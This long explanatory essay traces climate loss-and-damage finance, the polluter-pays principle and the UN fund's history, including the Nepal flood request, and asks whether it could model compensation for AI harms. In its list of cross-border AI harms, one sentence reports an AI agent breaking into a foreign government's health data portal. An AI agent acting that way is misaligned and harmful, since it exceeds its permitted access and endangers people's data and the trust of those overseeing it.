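# Climate loss-and-damage finance and the polluter-pays principle as a model for AI risk compensation

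## What do "loss and damage" and "polluter pays" mean, and why apply them to AI?

Loss and damage is climate negotiators' term for harm from climate change that neither emissions cuts nor adaptation has prevented, including harm that nobody can price, such as a lost homeland. The polluter-pays principle holds that those who cause pollution, or the risk of it, should bear its cost. Poor countries have emitted little but suffer greatly from climate change, and for more than thirty years they have used the two ideas together to argue that high emitters owe them compensation. In 2022 states agreed to create a UN fund for responding to loss and damage (the climate fund). AI invites a similar complaint, since a handful of companies in a few countries build systems whose failures could hurt people anywhere. Whether the two cases are similar enough to justify compensation for AI harm depends partly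 on what the climate terms mean, and "polluter pays" in particular has meant quite different things.

### Three kinds of climate spending

Mitigation means emitting less greenhouse gas or absorbing more of it, such as by closing a coal plant and building a wind farm. Adaptation means changing people's surroundings so they can cope with a changed climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* gives the example of a seawall that can hold back a storm surge. Spending on loss and damage addresses the harm that occurs when both fail or come too late. If a cyclone's storm surge tops the seawall and flattens a village, either someone else pays to rehouse the villagers or they bear the loss themselves.

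*Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* distinguishes adaptation from compensation by their causal roles. Adaptation prevents climate change from harming people without stopping the change itself, while compensation addresses the harm that still occurs. The two are harder to separate in accounts. If a government rebuilds a broken seawall a metre higher, part of the bill is for repair and part is for adaptation, and no agreed rule divides it. *What is loss and damage finance and why does it matter*, from the Indian think tank CEEW, attributes this overlap to missing definitions and accounting standards.

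The philosopher Mintz-Woo explains in *Compensation Duties* that, in legal usage, "damage" is harm that can be remedied or replaced, such as a wrecked house, while "loss" is harm that cannot be, such as a destroyed historical artefact. The distinction matters for compensation because, for people whose lives are bound up with a particular place, no amount of money makes up for losing it.

### From a rule about prices to a claim of justice

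The polluter-pays principle began as a rule about prices and trade. It was first stated internationally in *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies*, a 1972 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to its mostly rich member states. Clean air and water are scarce, but a factory that pollutes them often pays nothing for doing so, and the prices of its goods then leave out part of their cost. Under the principle, public authorities should decide what state of the environment is acceptable, and polluters should pay to achieve it, so that their prices include the expense. Governments should not cover that expense with subsidies that significantly distort trade. The aim is not zero pollution, because past a certain point further cuts may not be worth what they cost.

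Victims have no part in this scheme. In *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), the OECD acknowledged that the 1972 definition does not imply that a polluter pays anything to anyone. Some lawyers and governments inferred that a firm that met the official standard owed neither tax nor compensation for the pollution the standard still allowed. The 1972 text also set aside cross-border pollution and the problems of developing countries, yet developing countries now draw on the principle in their loss-and-damage claims over cross-border pollution.

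The principle then widened. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) still dealt with the costs of controlling pollution, but by 1989 another OECD recommendation held that public funds should not pay for the risk or consequences of accidental pollution. That change is relevant to AI because much of the worry about AI concerns accidents that have not happened. A Belgian law of 1999 made polluters at sea liable for repairing damage as well as preventing it. The OECD called this wider version the principle "in a broad sense", and noted in 2002 that no binding international instrument gave it a clear and precise basis. The OECD withdrew the 1972 recommendation in November 2023, long after the principle had passed into national laws and treaties.

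Governments included the polluter-pays idea in Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It calls on national authorities to promote the "internalization of environmental costs", which means making those who carry out an activity bear the costs it imposes on others. Authorities are to take into account the idea that polluters should normally pay for their own pollution, with regard for the public interest and without distorting international trade and investment. The declaration covers compensation separately, in Principle 13, which calls on states to develop law on liability and compensation for the victims of pollution, including damage beyond their borders.

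In climate politics, the older name has since come to cover both ideas. The Observer Research Foundation's *The Loss And Damage Fund* (2025) describes the early proposal for a fund, with mandatory contributions from developed countries, as compensation based on polluter pays. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Implementing innovative finance instruments for loss and damage* (2025) grades ways of raising money by whether they target those most responsible. Its criteria are polluter pays and historical responsibility, which applies the same principle to past conduct, so that past emissions create present debts. Mintz-Woo sums up the principle as "you break it, you bought it" and credits the OECD with a rule that covered compensation from the start, but the 1972 text did not cover it.

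A hypothetical factory shows how much readings of the polluter-pays principle can differ. It puts 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river, and each tonne does $50 of harm to a village downstream. Removing the waste costs $30 a tonne for the first 60 tonnes and $80 a tonne for the other 40. The efficient choice is to remove only the first 60 tonnes, since each of the last 40 costs more to remove than the harm it does. Under the 1972 rule, the government limits the factory to 40 tonnes of waste, and the factory spends $1,800 on cleaning and owes nothing more. A tax of $50 a tonne leads to the same clean-up and also raises $2,000, which the government may spend on anything. Either way, the village still suffers $2,000 of harm a year. A claim for repair sends that $2,000 to the village. It can also cover pollution from the years before the limit, which no tax can now deter.

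The payer may even differ between the readings. A price works best where it is cheapest to collect and changes behaviour most. The OECD describes a European Commission approach that lets a government treat a product's maker as the "polluter" for these reasons, rather than whoever threw the product away, and notes that equity plays no part in the choice. A government can't choose the payer this way when the payment is meant to repair a loss, because the payer has to be connected with the victim's loss.

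The two sometimes coincide. Mintz-Woo defends compensation partly on the grounds that making emitters pay for the harm they cause gives them the right incentive to cause less. But that argument hardly applies to emissions from 1950, and past emissions are a large part of what poor countries complain about.

### Who pays, and on what ground

A demand for repair belongs to corrective justice, which concerns repairing a loss that one party caused another. Distributive justice concerns fair shares of benefits and burdens, regardless of who caused what. A rich country that had never burned coal or oil would owe nothing for climate harm under corrective justice, but might still owe a good deal under distributive justice.

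According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles for dividing the costs. Under the polluter-pays principle, now understood as a claim of justice, those who caused the problem pay in proportion to their contribution. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the harmful activity pay, whether or not they caused the harm. Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources pay, regardless of who caused it. All three have serious critics. Mintz-Woo also points out that none of them directly separates duties to mitigate or adapt from duties to compensate. For example, showing that a rich state should help pay for another country's wind farms does not establish that it owes anyone damages.

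Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every state has a duty to protect the climate, but the duties differ in size and kind. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration bases the difference on both the pressure that developed societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they have. The principle therefore combines polluter pays with ability to pay, but doesn't rank them. That vagueness probably helped states agree to it, but it also means the principle cannot settle a dispute between a rich country that emitted little and a middle-income country that emitted a lot.

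### Carrying the argument over to AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American. Their closest rivals are mostly Chinese, so most of the work takes place in the United States and China. The list is short because of the entry costs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that few corporations and state agencies have the data, computing power, talent and legal capacity to run AI on a large scale. Computing power is also concentrated. Ray's *Common but Different Futures* (2022) puts the American share of four large cloud companies' data-centre zones at 39.5 per cent.

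Four kinds of harm could cross borders from there:

- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, may break into foreign networks, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026.
- People may misuse a model to sabotage another country's infrastructure or flood it with disinformation.
- Workers may lose their livelihoods to systems that companies abroad built and profit from.
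- A catastrophe may follow, for which Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of AI in military or nuclear systems starting or escalating a conflict, with consequences beyond what any one state could remedy.

AI is already causing smaller harms. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* cites cancer-detection systems that were trained on data from patients in rich countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South.

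Few authors have applied climate compensation to these risks directly. Tran comes closest, surveying what AI could borrow from vaccine-injury schemes, nuclear liability, financial rescues and environmental regimes, but deliberately proposes no specific institution. Ray wants to revive common but differentiated responsibilities for AI, but to address data centres' carbon emissions rather than the dangers of the models. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on the same principle to discuss unequal capacities to realise rights. Writing from a public finance perspective, Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, separate taxes that price harmful activity from taxes that redistribute AI's costs and gains. This is close to the distinction between deterring and repairing harm, but they write mainly about American tax policy. The argument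 below is therefore partly a reconstruction from published ideas that nobody seems to have combined in quite this form.

1. A few actors, namely frontier developers and their host countries, impose a serious risk on people in other countries.
2. The people exposed did little to create the risk and had little say in it.
3. The gains from the risky activity go mainly to those few actors.
4. Climate justice requires actors who stand in this position to compensate the people they expose.
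5. So frontier developers and their host countries owe compensation too.

In premise 1, "a few actors" is easier to establish than "impose a serious risk", because climate change is already doing measurable damage, while the worst AI harms are still possibilities. Climate ethics does have a category for possible harms. *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (Page, 2011) distinguishes payment for past injustice from payment for exposure to ongoing or future risk. The premise depends on whether anyone can owe compensation before harm has occurred, and whether anyone can trace AI harm to its source once it has.

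Oweke's description of AI as "developed by a few but deployed to many" gives Premise 2 some support, as does the limited influence most governments have over how companies build it. But many people outside the host countries choose to use AI, whereas islanders have no choice about rising seas. How much that choice weakens the claim is part of the question of whether those who create a risk should pay for it.

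On premise 3, Faivre and Cen find that the actors who generate AI's social harms generally do not experience them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that cross-border services make it easier to obscure who is accountable. Neither point shows that developers keep all the gains, since users also benefit and some of them are poor. The question is whether those who profit from a risky technology should pay even if they did no wrong.

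Premise 4 concerns only the climate, and it is the easiest to accept too quickly. When states created the climate fund, they may have agreed to much less than the premise needs. The premise also depends on whether those best able to pay should carry the cost. If the climate duty rests on ability to pay, then premises 1 to 3 are irrelevant, and a rich country with no AI industry would owe as much as an equally rich one that hosts several frontier developers.

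The conclusion names both companies and host countries as debtors, but they may not both owe compensation. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration requires states, not firms, to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction do not damage the environment of other states. Whether companies or host countries would owe compensation for AI harm is therefore a separate question, and the answer affects how a fund for AI harm would have to differ from the climate fund. The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that whatever makes compensation due in the climate case is present in the AI case. How far the climate model applies to AI depends on that assumption, which none of the numbered premises supports.

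## What did states agree when they created the loss-and-damage fund, and what has it paid?

The earliest plan for a loss-and-damage fund would have required much more of rich countries than the current fund does. In 1991, while governments were negotiating the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of island and low-lying coastal countries. Industrialised countries would pay into the pool every year, and the most vulnerable countries could claim for losses from sea-level rise once the sea had risen by an agreed amount. Half of each contributor's payment would depend on its share of the contributors' combined national income, and half on its share of their carbon dioxide emissions. The islands took the idea from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents, under which states divided part of the cost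 of compensation by national income and the rest by the thermal power of their reactors.

Suppose the pool needed $1 billion in some year. A country with 20 per cent of the contributors' income and 30 per cent of their emissions would owe 25 per cent, or $250 million. An equally rich country with 10 per cent of the emissions would owe $150 million. A country's bill thus depended on its wealth as well as its pollution. The formula used recent emissions, so it ignored most of the historical responsibility that poor countries now stress. But payments were compulsory and rose with a country's emissions, whereas payments to the climate fund are voluntary and not tied to emissions.

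### Thirty years from proposal to fund

Industrialised countries would not accept the pool. The convention that states signed in 1992 lists insurance among the measures to consider for vulnerable countries, but it does not explicitly cover loss and damage. According to a March 2026 briefing from Climate Funds Update, a website that tracks public climate money, developed countries long resisted progress on paying for such harm.

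States created the first institution, the Warsaw International Mechanism, in 2013 at COP19 in Warsaw (a COP is the yearly conference of the states that are party to the convention). It was set up to share knowledge and coordinate support, and had no money of its own to hand out. A later review added a network for technical advice, whose first case, in 2025, was Vanuatu, 34 years after that country had proposed the pool.

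The 2015 Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article, Article 8, in which states recognise the importance of averting, minimising and addressing it and undertake, in rather soft language, to cooperate on it. Developed countries accepted the article on the condition that paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the agreement would say that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". They also kept loss and damage out of Article 9, which sets out their obligations to provide climate finance.

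Paragraph 51 stops poor countries from basing a compensation claim on Article 8, the most obvious treaty article for one. They can still rely on whatever duties states have under other international law, on which the International Court of Justice gave an opinion in 2025. Several island states, including Nauru and the Cook Islands, declared when they joined the agreement that they were giving up no rights under the law of state responsibility.

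In 2022, floods affected 33 million people in Pakistan, which chaired the main bloc of developing countries at that year's COP27 in Egypt. The European Union, which had opposed a new fund, offered late in the talks to accept one if it served the most vulnerable countries and drew on a wider group of donors. States then agreed to create the fund and left its design to a committee of ten members from developed countries and fourteen from developing ones. They continued to rule out liability, and the preamble to the COP28 decision of 2023 repeats an understanding from Egypt that the funding arrangements "are based on cooperation and facilitation and do not involve liability or compensation". In July 2023, a member of Congress asked John Kerry, the American climate envoy, whether the United States would pay climate reparations. He answered, "under no circumstances".

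The committee spent much of its time arguing about the fund's size and purpose. Developing countries wanted it to support all of them, and to cover everything from the weeks after a disaster to years of reconstruction, as well as slow changes such as sea-level rise. Developed countries replied that humanitarian agencies, development banks and others already did much of this, and that the fund should fill particular gaps for a limited number of especially vulnerable countries. Developing countries also wanted the fund to be able to commit at least $100 billion a year. Developed countries objected that the committee had no mandate to discuss scale, and the final text contains no figure. COP28 in Dubai adopted the committee's recommendations on its first day, which surprised most people there.

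### Who runs the fund, and who can apply

Developing countries hold fourteen of the board's twenty-six seats, and developed countries hold twelve. Two of the fourteen belong to small island states and two to the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states. Developing countries cannot pass a decision on their own, because the board tries to decide by consensus and, when that fails, needs four-fifths of the votes. With everyone present, any six members can block a decision.

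The World Bank holds the money as trustee and houses the fund's staff for an initial four years. Developed countries argued that this would get the fund running sooner and attract more contributions. Developing countries feared that it would weaken the fund's accountability to the states in the convention. They accepted the Bank on eleven conditions, including that institutions in recipient countries can get money directly rather than through a UN agency or development bank.

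That condition has caused trouble because it conflicts with the World Bank's usual practice. Under the trustee agreement, a recipient's safeguards and standards must be "functionally equivalent" to those of the big development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with the method for judging this. Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role*, reports from unnamed sources that the Bank disagreed with the board's method. In July 2026 the dispute stalled even a small programme to help countries prepare for loss and damage, because board members could not agree on who should sign the funding agreements. Hong writes for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries, but the account of that deadlock is based largely on what board members said in open session.

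Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change can apply to the fund. Its rules do not list these countries, so the old disagreement over how many to cover remains. The fund covers economic and non-economic harm, whether sudden or slow. An applicant does not have to show what share of its loss is due to emissions, or whose emissions they were.

The fund is running a trial phase, which its board agreed in Barbados in April 2025. The board allotted $250 million, enough for 12 to 50 grants of $5 million to $20 million each, and reserved at least half for small island states and the least developed countries. Many members from developing countries disliked this minimum share and insisted that it set no precedent, presumably because countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines belong to neither group. Members from developed countries wanted the fund to offer more than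 grants, and won a clause that allows recipients to combine a grant with other kinds of finance later.

The trial phase was also supposed to let governments receive money directly into their budgets and decide how to spend it, but as of March 2026 that route was not yet working. Climate Funds Update expected most of the first grants to fund separate projects through the same intermediaries that other climate funds use.

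### What contributors owe and what they have given

The COP28 decision deals with contributions mainly in paragraphs 12 and 13. In paragraph 12, states "urge" developed countries to continue to provide support and "encourage" others to provide it "on a voluntary basis". In paragraph 13, they invite contributions to get the fund started, with developed countries taking the lead. Arab states have argued that "on a voluntary basis" applies only to the other countries, while developed countries understand all contributions as voluntary. Under either reading, developed countries are not obliged to pay, because the decision only urges them to.

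Neither paragraph gives any guide to how much a country should contribute, such as a minimum, a scale or a link to its emissions. During the negotiations, developing countries had asked for contributions to be guided by the polluter-pays principle and by common but differentiated responsibilities. The agreed text was weaker than the rules states wrote in 2011 for the Green Climate Fund, an older UN fund for mitigation and adaptation. That fund "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties", whereas the loss-and-damage fund "is able to receive contributions from a wide variety of sources".

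Climate Funds Update lists what each contributor had pledged and paid by 7 February 2026. These are some of the pledges from COP28, in millions of dollars. Exchange rates cause small differences between pledges and payments.

| Contributor | Pledged at COP28 | Paid in by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 108.9 | 0 |
| France | 108.9 | 53.1 |
| Germany | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 100.0 | 15.0 |
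| United Kingdom | 50.6 | 52.2 |
| Ireland | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| United States | 17.5 | 17.6 |

The pledges were not proportional to responsibility for climate change. Ireland pledged more than the United States, which has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country. The United Arab Emirates, which the convention does not class as a developed country, pledged as much as Germany. The United States accounts for roughly half of both the income and the current emissions of the rich industrialised countries, so under the 1991 formula it would have owed about half of the pool. It pledged about 2 per cent of the total. It paid that pledge in full but withdrew from the board in March 2025.

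By February 2026, contributors had pledged $817 million, signed agreements for about $591 million of this, and paid in $445 million. New pledges had slowed to about $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025, and the total had risen to only $822 million by October 2026. The fund's first formal replenishment will start in 2027 at the earliest.

By 29 June 2026 the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, an average of $15.9 million each. Staff had finished processing four of them, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, in time for the July board meeting, but the board did not consider them. Instead, it asked for a first package of varied requests at its next meeting, set aside $100 million for that package, including fees, and moved the meeting from October to December. According to Hong, members from developed countries had wanted to wait even longer. If the $100 million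 comes on top of the original $250 million, the board has earmarked $350 million, which is most of the cash contributors had paid in by February but only about an eighth of the sum requested.

Estimates of the wider need run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino put the climate damage that developing countries would still suffer after adapting at $290 billion to $580 billion in 2030. A Climate Funds Update briefing cites Richards and colleagues (2023) both for a current figure of around $400 billion a year and for a range of $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030. These numbers depend heavily on how much warming and adaptation the modellers assume, so the precise range deserves little trust, but the order of magnitude is more reliable. At $447 billion a year, everything that contributors have pledged since 2023 would cover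 about sixteen hours of that need.

The amount needed to recover from a disaster is also different from the amount emitters owe. Storms and floods would have caused some of the damage even in an unwarmed climate, and under corrective justice, emitters would not owe compensation for that part. The fund's first emergency showed how hard it can be to separate the two amounts.

### Nepal's request

On 26 August 2026, about two square kilometres of rock wall and glacier ice broke away from a mountainside in northern Nepal and fell about 1,400 metres to the valley floor. The debris and meltwater reached a border post 22 kilometres downstream within seven minutes, according to World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*. The flood killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Nepal's government estimated the loss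 and damage at $2.69 billion or more and the cost of recovery and rebuilding at $4.71 billion.

Five days after the flood, the finance and environment ministers wrote to the fund to ask for urgent help. The fund had no emergency procedure, its application period had closed, and its board was not due to meet until December. Board members for the least developed countries, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region demanded an extraordinary meeting. It took seven weeks of pressure to get one, according to *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) by Fill The Fund, which campaigns for larger contributions. The board met online on 22 October and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, including a $1.6 million oversight fee.

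The remaining $20 million is the most a country can request in one application, but less than half a per cent of what Nepal needs to rebuild. ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026) reports that other donors, in Nepal and abroad, had given around $102 million by the end of September. The fund offered about a fifth of that amount, and did so later.

Nepal's environment ministry prematurely announced that the fund had "approved" the money, in a statement relayed by Prokerala's *Loss and Damage Fund approves US$20 million for Nepal's flood-hit communities* (2026). Nepal still has to submit a detailed spending proposal, and the board has to approve it before the trustee can transfer anything. The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) found no firm timeline for this. Five days after the meeting,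 The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) noted that the fund had yet to disburse money to any country.

The board does not appear to have approved or paid anything since. At COP31 in November, New Zealand's negotiators still spoke of the first approvals as yet to come. The board next meets from 15 to 18 December 2026.

Members argued at the October meeting about what the decision would mean for other countries. Jan Dusík, who represents the European Union, said it was "not a precedent" but that the fund could learn from it. Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh replied, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning". After Hurricane Melissa devastated parts of Jamaica in 2025, the board's French co-chair at the time had said the fund was not for humanitarian response and would come in at the next stage. Nepal's request made that division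 harder to maintain.

Developed countries have an obvious financial motive for caution, but there is also a separate concern about fairness. The board had very little money and 176 requests waiting, some for disasters that never made international news. If it pays for the most visible catastrophes first, an island losing a few centimetres of land a year may never receive money. In July, members from poor countries had made similar complaints about having to compete with one another. They wanted more money, whereas Dusík wanted to treat Nepal as an exception. Neither a rule for emergencies nor a fair queue will help much while the fund can pay for so few of the requests.

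#### Was warming to blame?

Early reports blamed a collapsing glacier, but scientists later found that the bedrock had given way first and taken the ice with it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that warming could still have played a part, contrary to what some climate sceptics concluded, because it also affects rock. Ice in the cracks of high mountains helps hold them together, and when it thaws the slope weakens. A retreating glacier also removes support from the rock beside it and adds meltwater. Sceptics also pointed out, as Awale reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, that people had recently built homes and infrastructure along a dangerous river. That may well explain part of the death toll, but it has no bearing on why the bedrock gave way.

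World Weather Attribution, a research group that studies how warming contributes to disasters, described climate change as a destabilising factor that acted on an existing geological weakness, but declined to call it the fundamental cause. A large earthquake in 2015 may also have weakened the rock. The group did not do its usual kind of study, which estimates how much more likely warming made a particular spell of weather. It also did not determine whether the collapse would have happened without climate change, as AsiaOne's *Climate change made deadly Nepal glacier and rock collapse more likely* (2026) reported. Manjeet Dhakal, an adviser to the least developed countries, cited the group as "strongly linking" the flood to warming. That was fair, but it would do little to help a claimant show a judge what share of $2.69 billion emitters should pay.

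The board never had to answer that question. The fund exists to help with loss and damage "associated with" the effects of climate change, a test broad enough to cover a slope that warming helped to weaken. The board could therefore promise Nepal money within two months, without a finding on cause. For the same reason, the $20 million does not measure how much of the damage anyone else had caused.

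### The dispute at COP31

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the climate talks in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without the overall political agreement, or "pact", meant to sum them up. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mostly blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. States did reach a decision on the climate fund, which was a separate agenda item, but the decision left out most of what developing countries had asked for.

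One request was for rapid payment. An early draft asked the board to prioritise fast procedures and to consider "triggers", measurable conditions under which the fund would pay after an extreme event without a fresh debate. China also wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) records the developed countries' replies. They first argued that the conference should give the fund no new guidance. The European Union thought the founding decision already contained enough, and later objected that singling out rapid payment amounted to "micro-managing" the board. New Zealand thought it was too early to give advice before the board had approved its first funding requests.

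New Zealand had a point about sequence, since a fund that has never paid anyone has little experience to draw on. But its argument is stronger against detailed instructions than against a general request to prioritize speed, and Nepal's seven weeks did provide some experience. In the adopted text, states encourage the board to draw on lessons from the trial phase, including its response at the extraordinary meeting, but do not mention rapid payment.

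The other request concerned money. The least developed countries wanted the conference to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". Arab states asked for at least a reference to paragraph 12 of the COP28 decision, and said they were "puzzled" that anyone could object to language that everyone had already accepted. The European Union and Canada answered that they were trying to shorten the text. Switzerland wanted the wording to match the fund's rules, which allow money from all sources. By the end, according to Hong, the text no longer mentioned even the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

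The board had a similar dispute in July, when developed countries resisted replacing "encouraging" new contributions with "urging" them, but that time they lost. Both words leave governments free to give nothing, but developing countries seem to want each text to single out developed countries because a long series of such texts might someday support a claim that these countries owe the money. Developed countries probably resist for the same reason. They also want large emerging economies and private sources to contribute, and a text that names only the traditional donors makes that harder to ask for.

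### Compensation, aid or insurance?

The fund's payments are not compensation, because they are not based on the size of the loss or on who caused it. Nepal requested the maximum allowed for any applicant, a limit that does not rise with the damage. Italy's emissions since 1900 do not affect what it owes the fund.

Pledges to the fund differ from legal settlements in how the amount is set and what the recipient gives up. Those who see the fund as a first instalment of reparations can argue that the disclaimer in the COP28 preamble may be only legal caution, since companies often settle lawsuits without admitting liability and everyone still treats the payment as compensation. But a company that settles pays a sum that reflects the alleged harm and its chances in court, and the claimant drops the case in exchange. No contributor to the fund calculated its pledge that way, and countries that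 receive grants don't drop any claims in return.

The fund as it stands does not work like insurance either. An insurer collects premiums beforehand and promises a known sum if a defined event occurs. Jamaica had cover of that sort when Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and within a fortnight the World Bank confirmed that a catastrophe bond would pay out its full $150 million. A year later, the climate fund had paid Jamaica nothing. The triggers that developing countries requested at COP31 would have made the fund somewhat more like insurance, but without steady contributions it would only have run out of money sooner. The 1991 pool would have charged the countries whose emissions were raising the sea, which made it closer to the liability insurance a driver buys for the benefit of other people than to a homeowner's policy.

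So the fund is mostly aid. Governments decide how much to give and when, and a board chooses among proposals, though donors on the board can block its decisions. It is unusual aid because recipient countries hold most of the seats, the money must go to harm connected with climate change, and rich countries have agreed to a text that urges them in particular to pay. That text suggests that rich countries have some special relation to the harm, but states have been careful not to settle whether this is because they caused much of it or simply because they are rich.

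The states that created the fund took care to deny that they were paying compensation, which weakens any argument that treats the fund as a precedent for making AI developers or their host countries pay. Premise 4 of that argument, that climate justice requires compensation, may still be true, but it has to be supported by the moral case for charging polluters, which the fund's contributors never accepted.

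## Should those who create a risk pay for it?

Rich countries have said that they owe no compensation for climate harm. Philosophers who disagree usually appeal to historical responsibility. Their critics have raised objections about what past emitters knew, who is still alive to pay, and who counts as a victim. Several of these objections have little force when applied to AI developers, while others have more force than in the climate case.

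### The case for charging past emitters

The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), begins with a rule that parents everywhere teach their children: clean up your own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes, but Shue cares at least as much about its fairness. Someone who enjoys the benefits of an activity and leaves the burdens to others without asking them has gained at their expense. Those others may then demand that the offender carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the unfair advantage. Industrialised countries grew rich through activities that damaged the atmosphere for everyone, so they should now bear extra burdens until they have made up the difference. Shue reserved the name "polluter-pays principle" for the OECD's rule about prices, but other writers have used it for his view.

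Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, worked out how to measure what each country owes. His "historical emission debt" is a sum over all the years that states agree to count:

debt = sum of (E − p × W)

For each year, E is the part of the country's emissions from that year still in the atmosphere, W is the same figure for the whole world, and p is the country's share of the world's population. A country that emitted more than its equal share per person has a positive debt, one that emitted less has a credit, and across all countries the debts and credits cancel out.

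If a country has always had a tenth of the world's people but emitted 40 billion of the 100 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas still in the air, it has exceeded its equal share by 30 billion tonnes and owes that amount. Neumayer would deduct this debt from the country's future emission rights. Over thirty years, the deduction would be 1 billion tonnes a year, ignoring the gas that nature slowly removes. In a year when global emissions were limited to 20 billion tonnes, the country could emit 1 billion tonnes, which is its equal share of 2 billion minus the deduction. To emit more, it would have to buy permits from countries that had emitted less than their equal share, and those countries would receive money through these sales.

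Neumayer gives three reasons for counting past emissions. First, warming depends on the greenhouse gases that have built up over time, not on any single year's emissions. Second, charging for past emissions follows from the polluter-pays principle. Third, nobody owns the planet's capacity to absorb these gases, so everyone should have an equal chance to use it, whenever they live. A country's debt, as he defines it, therefore measures how much of other people's share it has used, not how much it has harmed them. A country that has used less than its own share could collect payment even if climate change had never damaged anything on its territory.

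He did not expect rich countries to accept the full sum soon. He cites a 1998 estimate that equal shares of emission rights, with no debt for past emissions, would cost them $914 billion in 1990 dollars. The same global cut would cost them $119 billion if they kept emission rights in proportion to their existing emissions.

Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, considers both arguments and accepts much less of the debt. He would charge those who have exceeded a fair quota of emissions since 1990 and pass most of the remaining cost to the people best able to pay.

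### Ignorant emitters and dead ones

The owner of a coal-fired mill in 1850 could not have known that its smoke would help to flood islands. Caney thinks it extremely harsh to charge people for harm they could not have anticipated. Shue replies that this confuses punishment with responsibility. He argues that it would be unfair to punish the mill owner, for example by demanding double or triple damages, but that it would not be unfair to ask the owner to pay the ordinary cost of the damage, because someone who breaks something by accident and expects others to clean it up is treating them as servants.

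Neumayer overstates the law in adding that almost every legal system holds people liable for damage they caused in ignorance. A court deciding whether someone was negligent usually asks what a careful person could have foreseen. A better legal model is strict liability, under which people pay for certain kinds of harm however careful they were. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Victims don't have to prove carelessness under this rule, but as Weil describes it, it covers only the foreseeable results of a dangerous activity, so it would probably not make the mill owner liable.

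Caney asks why, if we should not punish people who did not know their emissions were harmful, we may still make them pay for the damage. In his view, Shue considers only what victims need and ignores what is fair to those who would pay. But somebody has to bear the cost, and the islander knew no more about the harm than the mill owner did and gained much less from the emissions. Between those two, Shue seems right that the mill owner should pay. Caney can avoid choosing between them only because he would have a third party pay, the world's most advantaged people.

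A more modest reply is to count emissions only from the date when ignorance stopped being an excuse. Many writers choose 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, but the dates under discussion run from 1840 to 1995, according to Butt (2016) in *Historical Emissions*. Caney misreads Neumayer as proposing a cut-off date in the mid-1980s. Neumayer says that the public became aware of the problem around then, but he denies that earlier emissions should be ignored or even discounted.

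The right date may differ from one emitter to another. *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Caney 2024) cites historical research showing that the oil companies Total and ExxonMobil knew about climate change in the 1970s. In 1965, the president of the American Petroleum Institute told its members about a report in which White House science advisers warned of dangerous climate change. The year 1990 may be a fair date for an ordinary motorist, but it is much too late for those companies.

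Butt answers the plea of ignorance differently. He argues that if past emitters would have carried on even had they known about the harm, their ignorance made no practical difference and should not cancel a debt that would otherwise exist. He requires near certainty that they would have, similar to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". Shue's observation that industrial states kept emitting long after the evidence came in offers some support. It is weaker evidence about 1850, though, because a society already built around coal and oil finds them harder to give up than one that is just starting to use them.

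The mill owner is also dead, and we do not usually make grandchildren pay for what their grandparents did. Shue answers that people in industrial countries today are not "completely unrelated" to earlier generations. A child born in Belgium in 1975 had far better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Caney points out that this bases the debt on benefiting from harm rather than causing it, which is a separate principle with its own problems.

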